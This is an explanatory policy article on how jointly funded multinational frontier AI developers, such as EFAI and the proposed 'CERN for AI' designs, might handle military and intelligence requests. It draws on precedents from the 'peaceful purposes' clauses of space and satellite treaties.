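# Military and Intelligence Requests to a Shared Frontier AI Developer

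## What is a pooled frontier AI body, and does one exist?

A pooled frontier AI body is an organisation that several states jointly fund and govern to develop frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, have built nearly all such models. Since about 2023 researchers have proposed a public alternative, often called a "CERN for AI" after the laboratory near Geneva where European states share the cost of particle accelerators. Member states would contribute money, computers and researchers, and each would get access to the result. On 2 December 2026 seven European governments launched the first venture that comes close, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

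Frontier models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A model that can find faults in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's, and one that summarises scientific papers can also summarise intercepted messages. A government that has helped pay for such a model therefore has a reason to bring the body a security request, which is a request for work on behalf of its armed forces, intelligence services or counterterrorism agencies.

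How the body can respond to a military or intelligence request depends largely on who holds the model weights. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training and that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run and adapt the model without the developer's help. If the body keeps the weights and lets members use the model over a network, it can notice and refuse uses it objects to. Once it hands over a copy, it has very little control over how that copy is used.

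"Frontier" is hard to define in practice because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, therefore defines frontier models as those that took the most computation to train and that may pose risks to national security. Training computation is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier.

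### Why states would pool

The economic argument for a pooled body is that several states can split the cost of training a model and each still have the whole model. Training costs the same whether the model serves one country or twenty. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 researchers and policy specialists, points out that the cost of running a model rises with the number of people who use it, so each country pays roughly for what it consumes.

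The cost of training a frontier model has been growing fast. Abecassis and colleagues start from the $480 million spent training Grok-4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and apply the 2.4-fold yearly growth seen from 2016 to 2024. This gives $1.1 billion for a leading training run in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The computer cluster costs more than the run, at $3 billion in 2025 and $20.6 billion by 2028 if prices keep rising 1.9-fold a year. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for several runs and many failed experiments. The projections are rough. Epoch AI, the research group behind much of the data, warns of significant limitations in its method, and the memo's notes include a much higher forecast from the chief executive of Anthropic, who expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Any error in the estimates is probably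 on the low side, which would strengthen the case for sharing.

Mid-sized states also start far behind in hardware. By the count Abecassis and colleagues use, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap if they are built on time and American suppliers keep selling the chips.

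A cheaper option for a state is to rent access to foreign models or download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Abecassis and colleagues concede that some open models trail the best closed ones by only about three months in certain capabilities, and that this is good enough for many commercial purposes. They reply that a foreign supplier can cut off or degrade its service, that open licences can restrict use, and that security agencies in the leading states will press developers to stop publishing weights once models become dangerous enough. Their case depends heavily on that last prediction. As long as strong open models keep appearing, a finance minister can fairly ask why the country should spend billions to close a gap of a few months.

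### Five designs

Proposals to pool frontier AI development differ widely in their aims and design. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose moving all advanced AI development into one guarded facility because they fear the technology will escape human control. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies to share the costs and keep a clear lead over rivals. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. Abecassis and colleagues want independence from American and Chinese suppliers.

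The philosopher William MacAskill worries most that one country or leader could end up controlling the most powerful AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" as a remedy and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Intelsat was the organisation through which states jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is defined here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

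| Design | Members | Exclusive mandate | Control of the weights | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that signs the treaty | Yes, worldwide | No rule on weights; one isolated site | No mention |
| US-led partnership, Belfield | United States, allies, companies | No ban; priority in chip sales | Central body, or licensed users in each state | No rule; F-35 fighter as the closest analogy |
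| CERN for AI, Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Works beside private firms | Member countries have ultimate control of the institution | Security among the aims |
| Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized AI powers | No | Founders decide later | Stronger militaries among the benefits; no rule |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | Nine founders; others buy in | Nearly | Founders hold encrypted parts | No clause on members' use |

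**Members.** MAGIC needs as many signatories as possible, because a moratorium fails if a large state stays outside it. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China as possible sponsors and would promise every other country the right to join. They admit that this conflicts with secrecy, and suggest that many countries join the ban but few take part in the research. MacAskill would start with the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip production. China could join later, and the United States would hold just over half the votes. Belfield would exclude adversaries altogether because of the risk of espionage.

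Researchers disagree about whether a pooled body could work without the United States. Belfield judges an allied project without the Americans to be very much second best, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China. Abecassis and colleagues propose such a project for "bridge powers", countries that have their own researchers, data and computers but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. They do not list these countries, and they acknowledge that the chips would still come from the United States.

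**Exclusivity.** An exclusive mandate requires members to stop frontier development outside the pooled body. MAGIC has the strictest version. Signatories would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of computation, make cloud companies enforce the limit, and withhold advanced chips from states that refuse to comply. The MAGIC proposal suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2023, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had already used. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and lets a member train a larger model elsewhere if the organisation approves and can verify that the model will not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research.

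Belfield's proposal would have a similar effect without a prohibition. Chip makers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it for a fixed period, while other developers would get them a generation late. Companies could still build whatever they liked with the remaining chips. The two remaining designs leave private developers in place. Abecassis and colleagues expect the body to supply a common base model that national firms adapt, and Petropoulos and colleagues describe theirs as a public catalyst alongside market reform and private investment.

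If the body has no monopoly and refuses a defence ministry's request, the ministry can go to a national company. Under MAGIC, the ministry would have no other lawful supplier of frontier models anywhere.

MacAskill proposes the most elaborate safeguard. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could reassemble the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the computing would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it succeeds. Splitting the weights would also stop any single member from secretly running a copy for its army.

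Belfield suggests that the partnership could either keep the weights and sell access over a network, or send copies to licensed companies and agencies in each member country, which could then adapt the model for particular uses. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations under international inspection. Inspectors would look for illicit copies and for adaptations that give the model dangerous abilities. Military adaptation in itself would not be a breach, because the paper has no rule against it.

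The other texts leave more undecided. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders choose whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish them openly or combine these approaches, and assume licensing only as an illustration. Hausenloy and colleagues never mention weights. Their facility would have no internet connection, its scientists would work in separate compartments, and anyone who leaked classified information could go to prison. This suggests that the models would stay inside. Members would receive the products of the research, such as medical discoveries. In the design by Petropoulos and colleagues, a board of member representatives would make the final decisions about the institution, and an independent expert board would advise on scaling and deployment.

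None of the five proposals contains a worked-out procedure for handling security requests. The MAGIC paper does not mention military use by members, which is odd because the body would hold a world monopoly on a dual-use technology and the paper compares its secrecy to that of the Manhattan Project. Petropoulos and colleagues list regional cybersecurity among the fields where AI could be decisive, and security is one of the three European priorities their institution would serve. Abecassis and colleagues expect their institution to strengthen members' military capabilities but propose no rule on who may ask for what.

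Belfield is more explicit about precedents for an allied AI project than about rules for its military use. Belfield considers CERN a poor model because particle physics, unlike frontier AI, has no significant dual-use implications. The better precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost and received access in tiers, while the United States came first and gained the greatest defence benefit. Belfield also ranks an allied project as more "peaceful" than a purely national or corporate one, meaning that rival states are less likely to feel threatened and start a conflict. The term does not limit what members' armed forces may do with the model.

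MacAskill's draft treaty has no clause on members' military use of the AI. The closest provision is a pledge not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil. That pledge bears on invasion and repression, but it doesn't make clear whether a founding member could get help with air defence or with sorting satellite images. The draft also says that constraints on the AI's design should keep it from being loyal to any single country, which could make it awkward for the project to tailor a model to one member's intelligence service. The note says that an international project would face less competitive pressure to develop dangerous military applications, and it favours banning some especially dangerous uses, but the draft includes neither idea as a rule on members' armed forces.

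### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI is much smaller than any of these designs. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the launch statement published by the French presidency. The statement describes a non-profit research laboratory that works by open science and takes on projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities. The starting funds are more than €1 billion, according to the statement. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to give the laboratory 100 million hours a year of computing time on public GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, for five years.

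Spread over a year, 100 million GPU hours equal about 11,400 chips running day and night, roughly half of the 24,000 in Jupiter, the German public supercomputer. The private money comes to €160 million a year. Petropoulos and colleagues asked for about thirty times EFAI's starting sum over three years, and that sum would buy about one leading training run at the 2026 price projected by Abecassis and colleagues. EFAI cannot match the largest companies on spending. The founders seem to know this, since the statement puts the laboratory's plans under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", after the type of system behind today's chatbots. Abecassis and colleagues also recommend that states with less money bet on new methods.

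EFAI's mandate is not exclusive. The founders say that Europe must keep supporting its existing AI companies and startups, and the plan does not call for members to stop developing models at home. EFAI has not yet produced the results that would show whether it is a pooled frontier body in the full sense. The governments have pooled the resources, and Telecompaper, a telecoms trade publication, reports in *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* that the laboratory will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. It should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

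In their opening case for the laboratory, the governments cite industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership, democratic resilience and technological sovereignty, but not defence. Sovereignty could include defence, since ministers also use the word when discussing weapons. The commitment to open science could matter more. If EFAI publishes its models, the armed forces of members and non-members can download them without making any request, and permission becomes an issue only when someone wants the laboratory's staff or computers to do the work.

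A firmer answer would have to come from the legal text. The founders want EFAI to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that EU law offers to groups of at least three member states for joint digital projects. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals, but the consortium did not yet exist at the launch. An EDIC's statutes describe its project and set its members' voting rights, so the seven founders could use them to allow security requests, exclude them or leave the matter to a later vote.

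## Why would member states ask it for military and intelligence help?

The French armed forces already use the kind of model that a pooled body would build. According to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026), their ministry has given Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of general-purpose models, a three-year contract for models, AI assistants and document-processing tools. The ministry wants to use these to speed up data analysis, staff work and operational decisions. France is also one of the seven founders of EFAI, the European laboratory with a civilian mandate, so its generals will probably consider asking the laboratory for something similar at some point.

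### Where the demand comes from

A general model needs little change before an army can use it. Developers specialise a finished model by giving it instructions and access to an agency's files, or by training it further on a modest set of examples. Either method costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, so a military version looks cheap to a defence minister whose country has already paid its share of that training. The larger expenses are secure computers, staff with clearance, and tests that teach officers when to distrust the output.

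Governments may also have paid because they were told the body would make them safer. Abecassis and colleagues include national security in the opening thesis of their memo. They argue that a mid-sized state that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on suppliers that can copy its data or withhold the best versions. A state that holds back to avoid this dependence falls behind in military operations and productivity, and may face AI-driven cyberattacks that its ordinary defences cannot stop. They propose that states pool their efforts, and write that even a partnership that never took the overall lead would "strengthen [its members'] military capabilities".

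They also argue that defence planning should not rely on a system whose supplier can legally refuse or revoke access. They have foreign companies in mind, and their example is Llama, Meta's family of open models, whose licence they say prohibits most military applications. The same concern applies to the pooled body. If the other members can vote down a request from one member's army, then by the same reasoning that army should not rely on its access. Founders who promote the project on security grounds therefore have to guarantee access for defence. Abecassis and colleagues promise member states guaranteed access to the models, but they do not say whether the guarantee covers armed forces.

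Official language in Brussels also leaves room for such requests. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* lists competitiveness, sovereignty and security as the aims of the European Frontier AI Initiative, a programme whose name is easily confused with EFAI's. "Security" there could mean reliable supply, safe models or defence, and a government that wants help for its army can read it as defence.

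If the shared developer has an exclusive mandate, military and intelligence agencies that would prefer another supplier have to ask it for help. A ministry then has to persuade a board of foreign governments, some of which may oppose its wars, instead of buying from a company.

The last reason is fear of being late. In June 2026 the French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, and the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) justifies this by citing the need to be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030. The wording matches an exception in the EU treaties that lets a government withhold information and set aside market rules for arms when it considers essential security interests to be at stake. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian defence think tank, reports that an American presidential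 memorandum also calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI, and that Washington has dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would follow principles shared by the whole alliance. The brief concludes that they need to be able to use advanced models in defence without the United States. If that view spreads, a shared European laboratory would be an obvious place for them to ask for help.

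### What the requests would look like

Requests would differ a good deal in how much the body's staff had to see in order to help.

Finding software flaws has the most obvious civilian use, since every state wants its hospitals and banks checked. It also has the clearest evidence of military value. In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues cited tests of models' ability to find previously unknown flaws, as well as real attacks. One was a campaign that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed as the first reported case of cyber espionage orchestrated by AI. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, so at least one government seems to have used a commercial model for cyber espionage. Models have since become much better at programming. In 2026 the EU drew up an action plan to help member states and organisations cope with AI's effects on cybersecurity.

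Intelligence services collect far more than their analysts can read. One seized phone can hold tens of thousands of messages in several languages, and a model can translate them, pick out names and places, and draft a summary overnight. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) lists image analysis and intelligence data processing among the growing military uses of AI, and data analysis is one purpose of the French contract with Mistral. No service would willingly send intercepted messages to a server run by people from a dozen countries. It would instead ask for a copy of the weights or a sealed installation that the body cannot inspect. If the body agreed, it could no longer tell whether the messages came from a terrorist cell or an opposition party.

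Counterterrorism agencies also want to screen large groups, such as travellers or visa applicants, for possible suspects. Governments publish little about the role of frontier models in this, and any tool would struggle because so few of the people screened are dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 10 million travellers are dangerous, and that a model catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in a thousand is right. A frontier model might do better than older systems because it can read documents and weigh context, but it would have to wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of innocent people before the police could act on a flag alone. The request would also require personal data on millions of people, many of them citizens of other member states, whose governments would have good reason to object.

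Requests for help with planning and logistics look milder, but no clear line separates planning a fuel convoy from planning an air strike. In November 2026 eight teams, three of them foreign, met in the Breton city of Rennes for a three-day contest on using military staff maps to improve army logistics, Le Monde Informatique reports. A disaster relief agency could use the same software. ICDS, however, wants European allies to have advanced models so that they can coordinate weapons with non-violent means in every domain of warfare at once. An army that starts by asking for help with supply tables will find it easy to ask for this next.

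Other members would be most nervous about weapons research. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) lists military research and development and drone control among the fields where AGI could bring enormous benefits. The evidence from 2026 that states would want this help is indirect. France's contract with Mistral covers the CEA, the atomic energy agency whose military division designs French nuclear warheads, and ONERA, the state aerospace laboratory. Both also do much civilian research, and Tech Newsday does not report any use of the models on weapons. Still, scientists with a general assistant on their internal network will probably use it for whatever they are working on.

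Much of the AI in weapons is far from the frontier. The Ukrainian GARA drone, pictured in an ICDS brief, has AI features and flies reconnaissance and strike missions. Software on a small aircraft has to run on a small computer, too small for a frontier model. A pooled body would therefore be more likely to get requests from the engineers who design and test such a drone than from the unit that flies it.

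### One flaw in many power grids

Suppose that a member state asks the body to check the control software of its power grid. The request looks civilian, and a grid operator might well make it without involving the military. The body's staff run the model on the software overnight and find a previously unreported flaw that lets a certain sequence of commands open circuit breakers without a password. The manufacturer sells this software in dozens of countries, so the same flaw exists in the grids of other members, of neighbouring states outside the membership, and of a state that the requesting government regards as an enemy.

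The few staff members who read the output and anyone who can open the server's logs are the first to know what it says. If the host state's law gives its security service access to the server, the service may know before the government that made the request.

The requesting state gets its report a few hours later. The report describes where the flaw is and how to trigger it, because the engineers have to reproduce the fault before they can test a repair. An attacker needs the same information, but if the report left it out, the repair team would have a warning it couldn't act on.

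The operator cannot fix the program alone, since the manufacturer owns the code. Someone has to tell the manufacturer about the flaw, and its home government may find out too. Writing and testing a fix might take weeks. Once the manufacturer releases the fix, the flaw is no longer secret, because specialists anywhere can compare the old and new versions and see what changed. Grid operators install updates slowly, as they often have to take equipment out of service. For some months, then, attackers know about the flaw while many grids still have it, and the slowest operators are often in the poorest states.

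The government faces the difficult choice much earlier, on the day the report arrives. Its cyber agency wants the fault repaired, but its foreign intelligence service may notice that the enemy's grid has the same fault and ask everyone to delay the repair. If the government agrees, the other members stay exposed to a fault that their own money helped to find, and the body's staff know this. The government could say that the report concerns its essential security interests and belongs to it alone.

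Telling every member about a flaw at once is not obviously better. In a body of twenty members, twenty governments would have a working means of attack before a fix existed, and a leak from one would endanger all. The software industry usually tells the manufacturer first and the public when the fix is ready, which is probably the best default here too. But this takes the decision away from the state that made the request, and an intelligence service that foresees this will advise its government not to send the software at all.

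Copies of the weights are attractive because a member could run the check at home, and nobody else would learn the result until it chose to share it. Keeping a flaw secret would still be risky, because every other member would have the same model. Any of them that scanned the same program would probably find the same flaw, perhaps in the same week.

### Would armies rather buy or build?

Armed forces may never make such requests, because they can buy commercial models or build their own. France does both. Besides the Mistral contract, the government has planned to spend more than €2 billion on defence AI by 2030, including on a supercomputer called Asgard, as the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale heard before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. That is about twice EFAI's starting sum. Euronews' *Manœuvres de l'OTAN* (2026) reports that France tested its own combat AI in NATO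 manoeuvres in June 2026 as an alternative to the American system.

This is decent evidence that a well-funded army with a capable domestic company doesn't need a pooled body today, but it is weaker evidence about the future. Abecassis and colleagues use cost projections that put the leading training run of 2028 at $6.6 billion, more than twice the French defence AI budget for the whole period. With that budget, France can adapt good models and run them securely, but it can't keep building the best ones. Most possible members of a pooled body have no equivalent of Mistral or Asgard.

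France has also begun organising international work on military AI separately. On 12 November 2026 it announced the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID) in Rennes. France first planned it as a NATO centre of excellence, a specialist body that a group of allies runs alongside the alliance. NATO has frozen the creation of new ones, so France is going ahead without accreditation and hopes to get it later. In October La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reported support from Britain, Germany and Italy despite early American resistance. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) reports that Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, but not Britain, declared their intention to join at a conference on 19 and 20 November. The centre will have at least 34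 staff, half of them French. Countries are expected to turn their declarations into commitments at a meeting in March 2027, and the centre is expected to be fully operational before the end of that year.

Four of EFAI's seven founders (France, Germany, Italy and Poland) are thus also behind the Rennes centre. The centre will not meet all their defence needs, because it will not build AI services for armies. Le Monde Informatique describes its job as developing common methods for evaluating and deploying military AI and helping allied systems work together. Another agency, AMIAD, builds and deploys the tools, but only for the French forces. The five armies that use the centre's methods will therefore still have to find a supplier. If European companies keep up with the frontier, the armies will buy from them. If the companies fall behind, the four governments that help set the requirements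 in Rennes and will have votes in EFAI could ask it for help.

Communications satellites show the same division over a longer period. Intelsat carried civilian traffic, and the armed forces set up their own classified systems. Forethought reports that the US Department of Defense still wanted to use the civilian network for everything that was not classified. It preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, because they work with simple ground stations that troops might carry. The telephone company AT&T was working on lower, moving satellites that needed much more expensive stations. The US government had several reasons to prefer geostationary satellites, including reach into developing countries, and Intelsat adopted them. So a military preference helped shape the civilian system even though the armed forces had their own satellites.

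Something similar could happen at an AI body. Armies would keep their secret work on national systems and use the shared model for the rest. They would also press early for features that suit them, such as a version that runs without an internet connection, but these would not be filed as security requests.

The satellite comparison fails on cost. The United States could afford a second satellite system, but a second frontier developer would cost billions a year, and mid-sized states are considering pooling their money because they can't afford a first one. Forethought also expects the military uses of AGI to matter more than those of satellites did, which makes a shared civilian version harder to keep separate from defence.

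Pressure on the body probably grows with exclusivity, though how much depends on how the rule treats armies. Intelsat's first agreements did not allow separate regional systems, but classified military networks went ahead, giving armed forces an alternative that regional operators lacked. The MAGIC proposal would ban rival training runs worldwide, leaving armies no such alternative. MacAskill's draft treaty is less strict, and members could still train models of up to 10^27 FLOP at home, about fifty times the computation behind GPT-4. An army with a model of that size would have little need to ask for help while the body's own models were only slightly larger, but its interest would rise each time the body scaled up and the limit stayed the same. In Belfield's version, outsiders get new chips a generation late, so the gap would stay roughly constant.

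Exclusivity also changes when governments ask. A government about to give up its national developers will demand defence access before it signs, while it can still threaten to stay out. A body without a monopoly is more likely to get its first serious request after a supplier cuts someone off or a war begins. No exclusive AI body exists yet, so all of this is inferred from incentives.

### How often would soldiers or spies be in charge?

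A government might treat advanced AI as a matter for its security agencies. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, from about May 2025, reports a three-hour online workshop whose eleven participants gave a 46% chance that the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian department, would run a US government project to build advanced AI. Six of the participants were professional forecasters, and five were specialists in American AI policy who had worked at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory.

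For this estimate, participants had to assume that the US government had led the project, deciding when training started and stopped and acquiring the finished model. They also had to assume that the project had produced the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035. If such a system first appeared in the United States by then, they put the chance that a government-led project had built it at only 34%. Multiplying this by the earlier estimate gives roughly a 16% chance, under the same condition, that a military or intelligence project gets there first. "Running" the project meant taking most of the decisions about its development and use, which involves much more control than receiving services from it.

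Eleven people is a small sample, and the organisers chose them partly through their own professional networks. The policy specialists estimated 53% and the forecasters 40%. Several participants at first overlooked the condition in the question, so the organisers treated their early answers as invalid. After the workshop, the organisers looked at past American technology projects, and a simple average across their categories gave a 77% chance of military or intelligence control. The participants never saw that figure, and seeing it might have raised their estimates.

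Four participants expected military control mainly because the government would want such an AI chiefly for national security. Three mentioned the Pentagon's large budget. One warned that military control might exclude foreign nationals, which would hurt the project because so many leading researchers are foreign. That objection would be nearly decisive in a multinational laboratory, since foreign governments would be paying for it and sending it staff. The 46% figure is therefore weak evidence about who would manage such a laboratory. The reasons behind it are more relevant, because a government that pays for AI on security grounds will expect security work in return, whoever manages the staff.

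The participants also gave only a 3% chance that the US government would use its legal powers to force a private company to build the system, but five of the eleven said this would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. If the developer were shared, the host state's government would be best placed to try something similar, because its police and courts could reach the computers and many of the staff unless the founding treaty gave them immunity.

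## What does a promise of "peaceful purposes" rule out?

Governments that want to keep a shared laboratory out of military and intelligence work can write a peaceful-purposes clause into its charter. Treaties on Antarctica, outer space and nuclear energy use the phrase, and lawyers have disagreed for more than sixty years about what it forbids. The non-military reading excludes all work for armed forces, while the non-aggressive reading excludes only unlawful or aggressive use, so states may still prepare to defend themselves. A laboratory asked to help with air defence would have to refuse under the first reading but could agree under the second.

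### How "peaceful" came to include armies

The dispute over the word "peaceful" began with spy satellites. Some early American proposals favoured keeping space non-military, but by the spring of 1958 American officials expected to have reconnaissance satellites soon and began to speak of "peaceful" use instead. They took this to include photographing an enemy's territory from orbit. The Soviet Union insisted that "peaceful" meant non-military and objected to the American satellites on that basis. It largely stopped objecting in 1963, as its own military satellite programme grew.

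The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not define "peaceful". Article IV has two parts. The first prohibits states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or anywhere else in space. The second reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and prohibits military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. Only the first part applies to orbit, where nearly all satellites are, so a spy satellite was lawful under Article IV whatever "peaceful" meant.

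The legal case for the non-aggressive reading rests on the UN Charter. Gantt (2003), a Washington lawyer, notes in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/ "Peaceful Uses" in the Exploration and Use* that the treaty requires states to follow international law in space, including the Charter, and that Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence. Gantt reasons that this right includes keeping forces ready beforehand. The United States, China and India have openly taken the non-aggressive position, and Russia has accepted it in practice. The US military also accepts the phrase "peaceful purposes". A US Space Force doctrine document from June 2020, quoted in War on the Rocks, acknowledges that the use of space is for peaceful purposes.

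Supporters of the non-military reading cite the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, on which the drafters of the space treaty drew heavily. The 1959 treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes only and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". Supporters also argue, with good logic, that a clause forbidding only aggression would add nothing, because the Charter already forbids aggression everywhere. Kilibarda (2016), writing on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues for a more pacifist reading of space law as a whole, but concedes that the space treaty's language about peace has not produced agreement on military use.

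In orbit, the non-aggressive reading has mostly won. States signed the 1967 treaty when both superpowers were known to have military satellites, and no government has formally protested against the American interpretation. *Peaceful Purposes*, a 2025 entry by Cesari, Blount and Salmeri for the International Institute of Space Law, still calls the phrase legally ambiguous. For the Moon, Salmeri reports universal agreement that the treaty outlaws all military activity, even for defence. That may slightly overstate the agreement, but governments plainly agree more about the Moon, where the drafters listed what they meant to ban, than about orbit.

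The founders of CERN avoided the problem by ruling out "work for military requirements". A charter that promises only "peaceful purposes" lets its members adopt the weaker meaning later, and they would find plenty of support in the history of space law.

### Intelsat banned what it could recognise

The satellite organisation Intelsat had no peaceful-purposes clause. The preamble to its permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, mentions world peace and the Outer Space Treaty, but the agreement's only military restriction applies to one category of service.

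Intelsat mostly sold "international public telecommunications", meaning telephone calls, telex, fax, data and television. The agreement did not restrict military use of these services. "Specialized" services, such as radio navigation, had lower priority, and Intelsat could provide them only for non-military purposes.

Defence ministries could therefore use the public service like any other customer. Government messages travelled alongside private ones, and Gantt writes that the technology made it practically impossible to tell them apart. Each member's national law decided, in the first instance, what its users could send. The ban on specialised military services seems to have made little difference to the armed forces, since those services would apparently have required special equipment on the satellites and Intelsat later offered none.

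Gantt takes this as evidence that Intelsat's founders held the non-aggressive reading. The inference is weak, because the agreement never uses the phrase "peaceful purposes". A simpler explanation is that the negotiators prohibited the military uses the organisation could recognise. A military navigation device on a satellite would have shown up in the design and the budget, but an officer's phone call looked like any other call.

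### Inmarsat changed its mind without changing its treaty

Inmarsat began work in 1979 to connect ships by satellite, and its founders chose much stricter words. Article 3 of the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976) reads: "The Organization shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes." But the convention also required Inmarsat to serve ships without discriminating by nationality, and defined a ship as a vessel of any type. So warships could be customers from the start, and the organisation had to decide what they could use the system for.

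Inmarsat's first answer depended on what the ship was doing. Auckenthaler, who was its general counsel, wrote in *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (1995) that a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress and safety calls and other humanitarian purposes. This policy was still less strict than the non-military reading, because it did not restrict warships on ordinary patrol.

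American and allied forces used Inmarsat in the Gulf War of 1991, and UN peacekeepers later used it in Somalia, Bosnia and Croatia. By 1995 Inmarsat had loosened its policy. Auckenthaler reports that peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces acting under the auspices of the UN Security Council could use the system even if they had to fight to accomplish their mission.

The members and staff allowed this by reinterpreting Article 3 rather than amending it. Wolf von Noorden's 1995 article in the Journal of Space Law, which Auckenthaler cites for the new policy, is subtitled "A Question of Treaty Interpretation". The convention gave some basis for the new reading, because it required the Assembly of member states to keep Inmarsat's activities consistent with the purposes and principles of the UN Charter as well as with the convention itself. The Charter lets the Security Council authorise force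 to restore peace, so authorised force could be read as serving a peaceful purpose.

Auckenthaler explains the wider method of reinterpreting the convention while defending another decision, Inmarsat's creation of a private company for handheld satellite phones. The convention did not explicitly allow this, and Auckenthaler admits that it would be hard to show that the founders had meant to allow it. But Auckenthaler argues that a treaty that creates an organisation works like a constitution. Membership had grown from 28 states to 75, and the founders' early intentions should not override the political will of the current members. Reinterpretation was also far quicker than amendment, which needed ratification by two thirds of the members. One amendment had taken four years to ratify, and another was still not ratified after more than six.

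Those who hold the non-military reading will object that soldiers in a firefight are not engaged in a peaceful activity, whoever sent them. IT Law Wiki's *International Maritime Satellite Corporation* calls the clause "less than a perfect solution" because it does not keep fighting forces off the system. The organisation's method is also a problem, because if the current members can redefine "peaceful", the clause protects a minority only while the majority shares its view.

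Defence ministries could complain that the new policy was too narrow. A country resisting an invasion is exercising its right of self-defence, but it may not have a Security Council resolution behind it, especially if the invader or one of its allies has a veto. As Auckenthaler describes the policy, that country's navy would not have qualified. In 1995 Inmarsat therefore took a position between the two readings, allowing some combat but not treating every lawful defensive war as peaceful.

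Enforcement must have been difficult in any case. By 1995 there were more than 50,000 mobile terminals, and the smallest fitted in a briefcase. Inmarsat ran the satellites, but its member companies sold the service and about 200 other firms built extra services on top of it, which left Inmarsat several steps away from the caller. It could probably find out who owned a terminal, but it would have had much more trouble telling whether a particular call concerned a rescue, a supply delivery or an attack.

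Navies have since become ordinary customers. Inmarsat's *Global Government Maritime Case Studies* (2020), a sales brochure, features the Spanish Navy and Operation Atalanta, the EU's naval mission against pirates. The satellite business had been a private company since 1999, so the brochure is weak evidence of what the treaty's founders meant by "peaceful purposes", but it does show that the phrase has done little to deter armed forces from becoming customers.

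### The Space Station let each partner decide

In the 1980s the United States invited its allies to help build a space station. Everyone agreed that it should be civil and serve peaceful purposes, but not on what that meant. In the 1988 negotiations the chief American negotiator claimed a right to use the American parts of the station, and the American share of its common resources, for national security. The United States alone would decide whether such uses were permissible. The European delegation took "peaceful purposes" to mean civil, non-military projects. It replied that the European parts would be governed by the convention of the European Space Agency, which limits the agency to "exclusively peaceful purposes".

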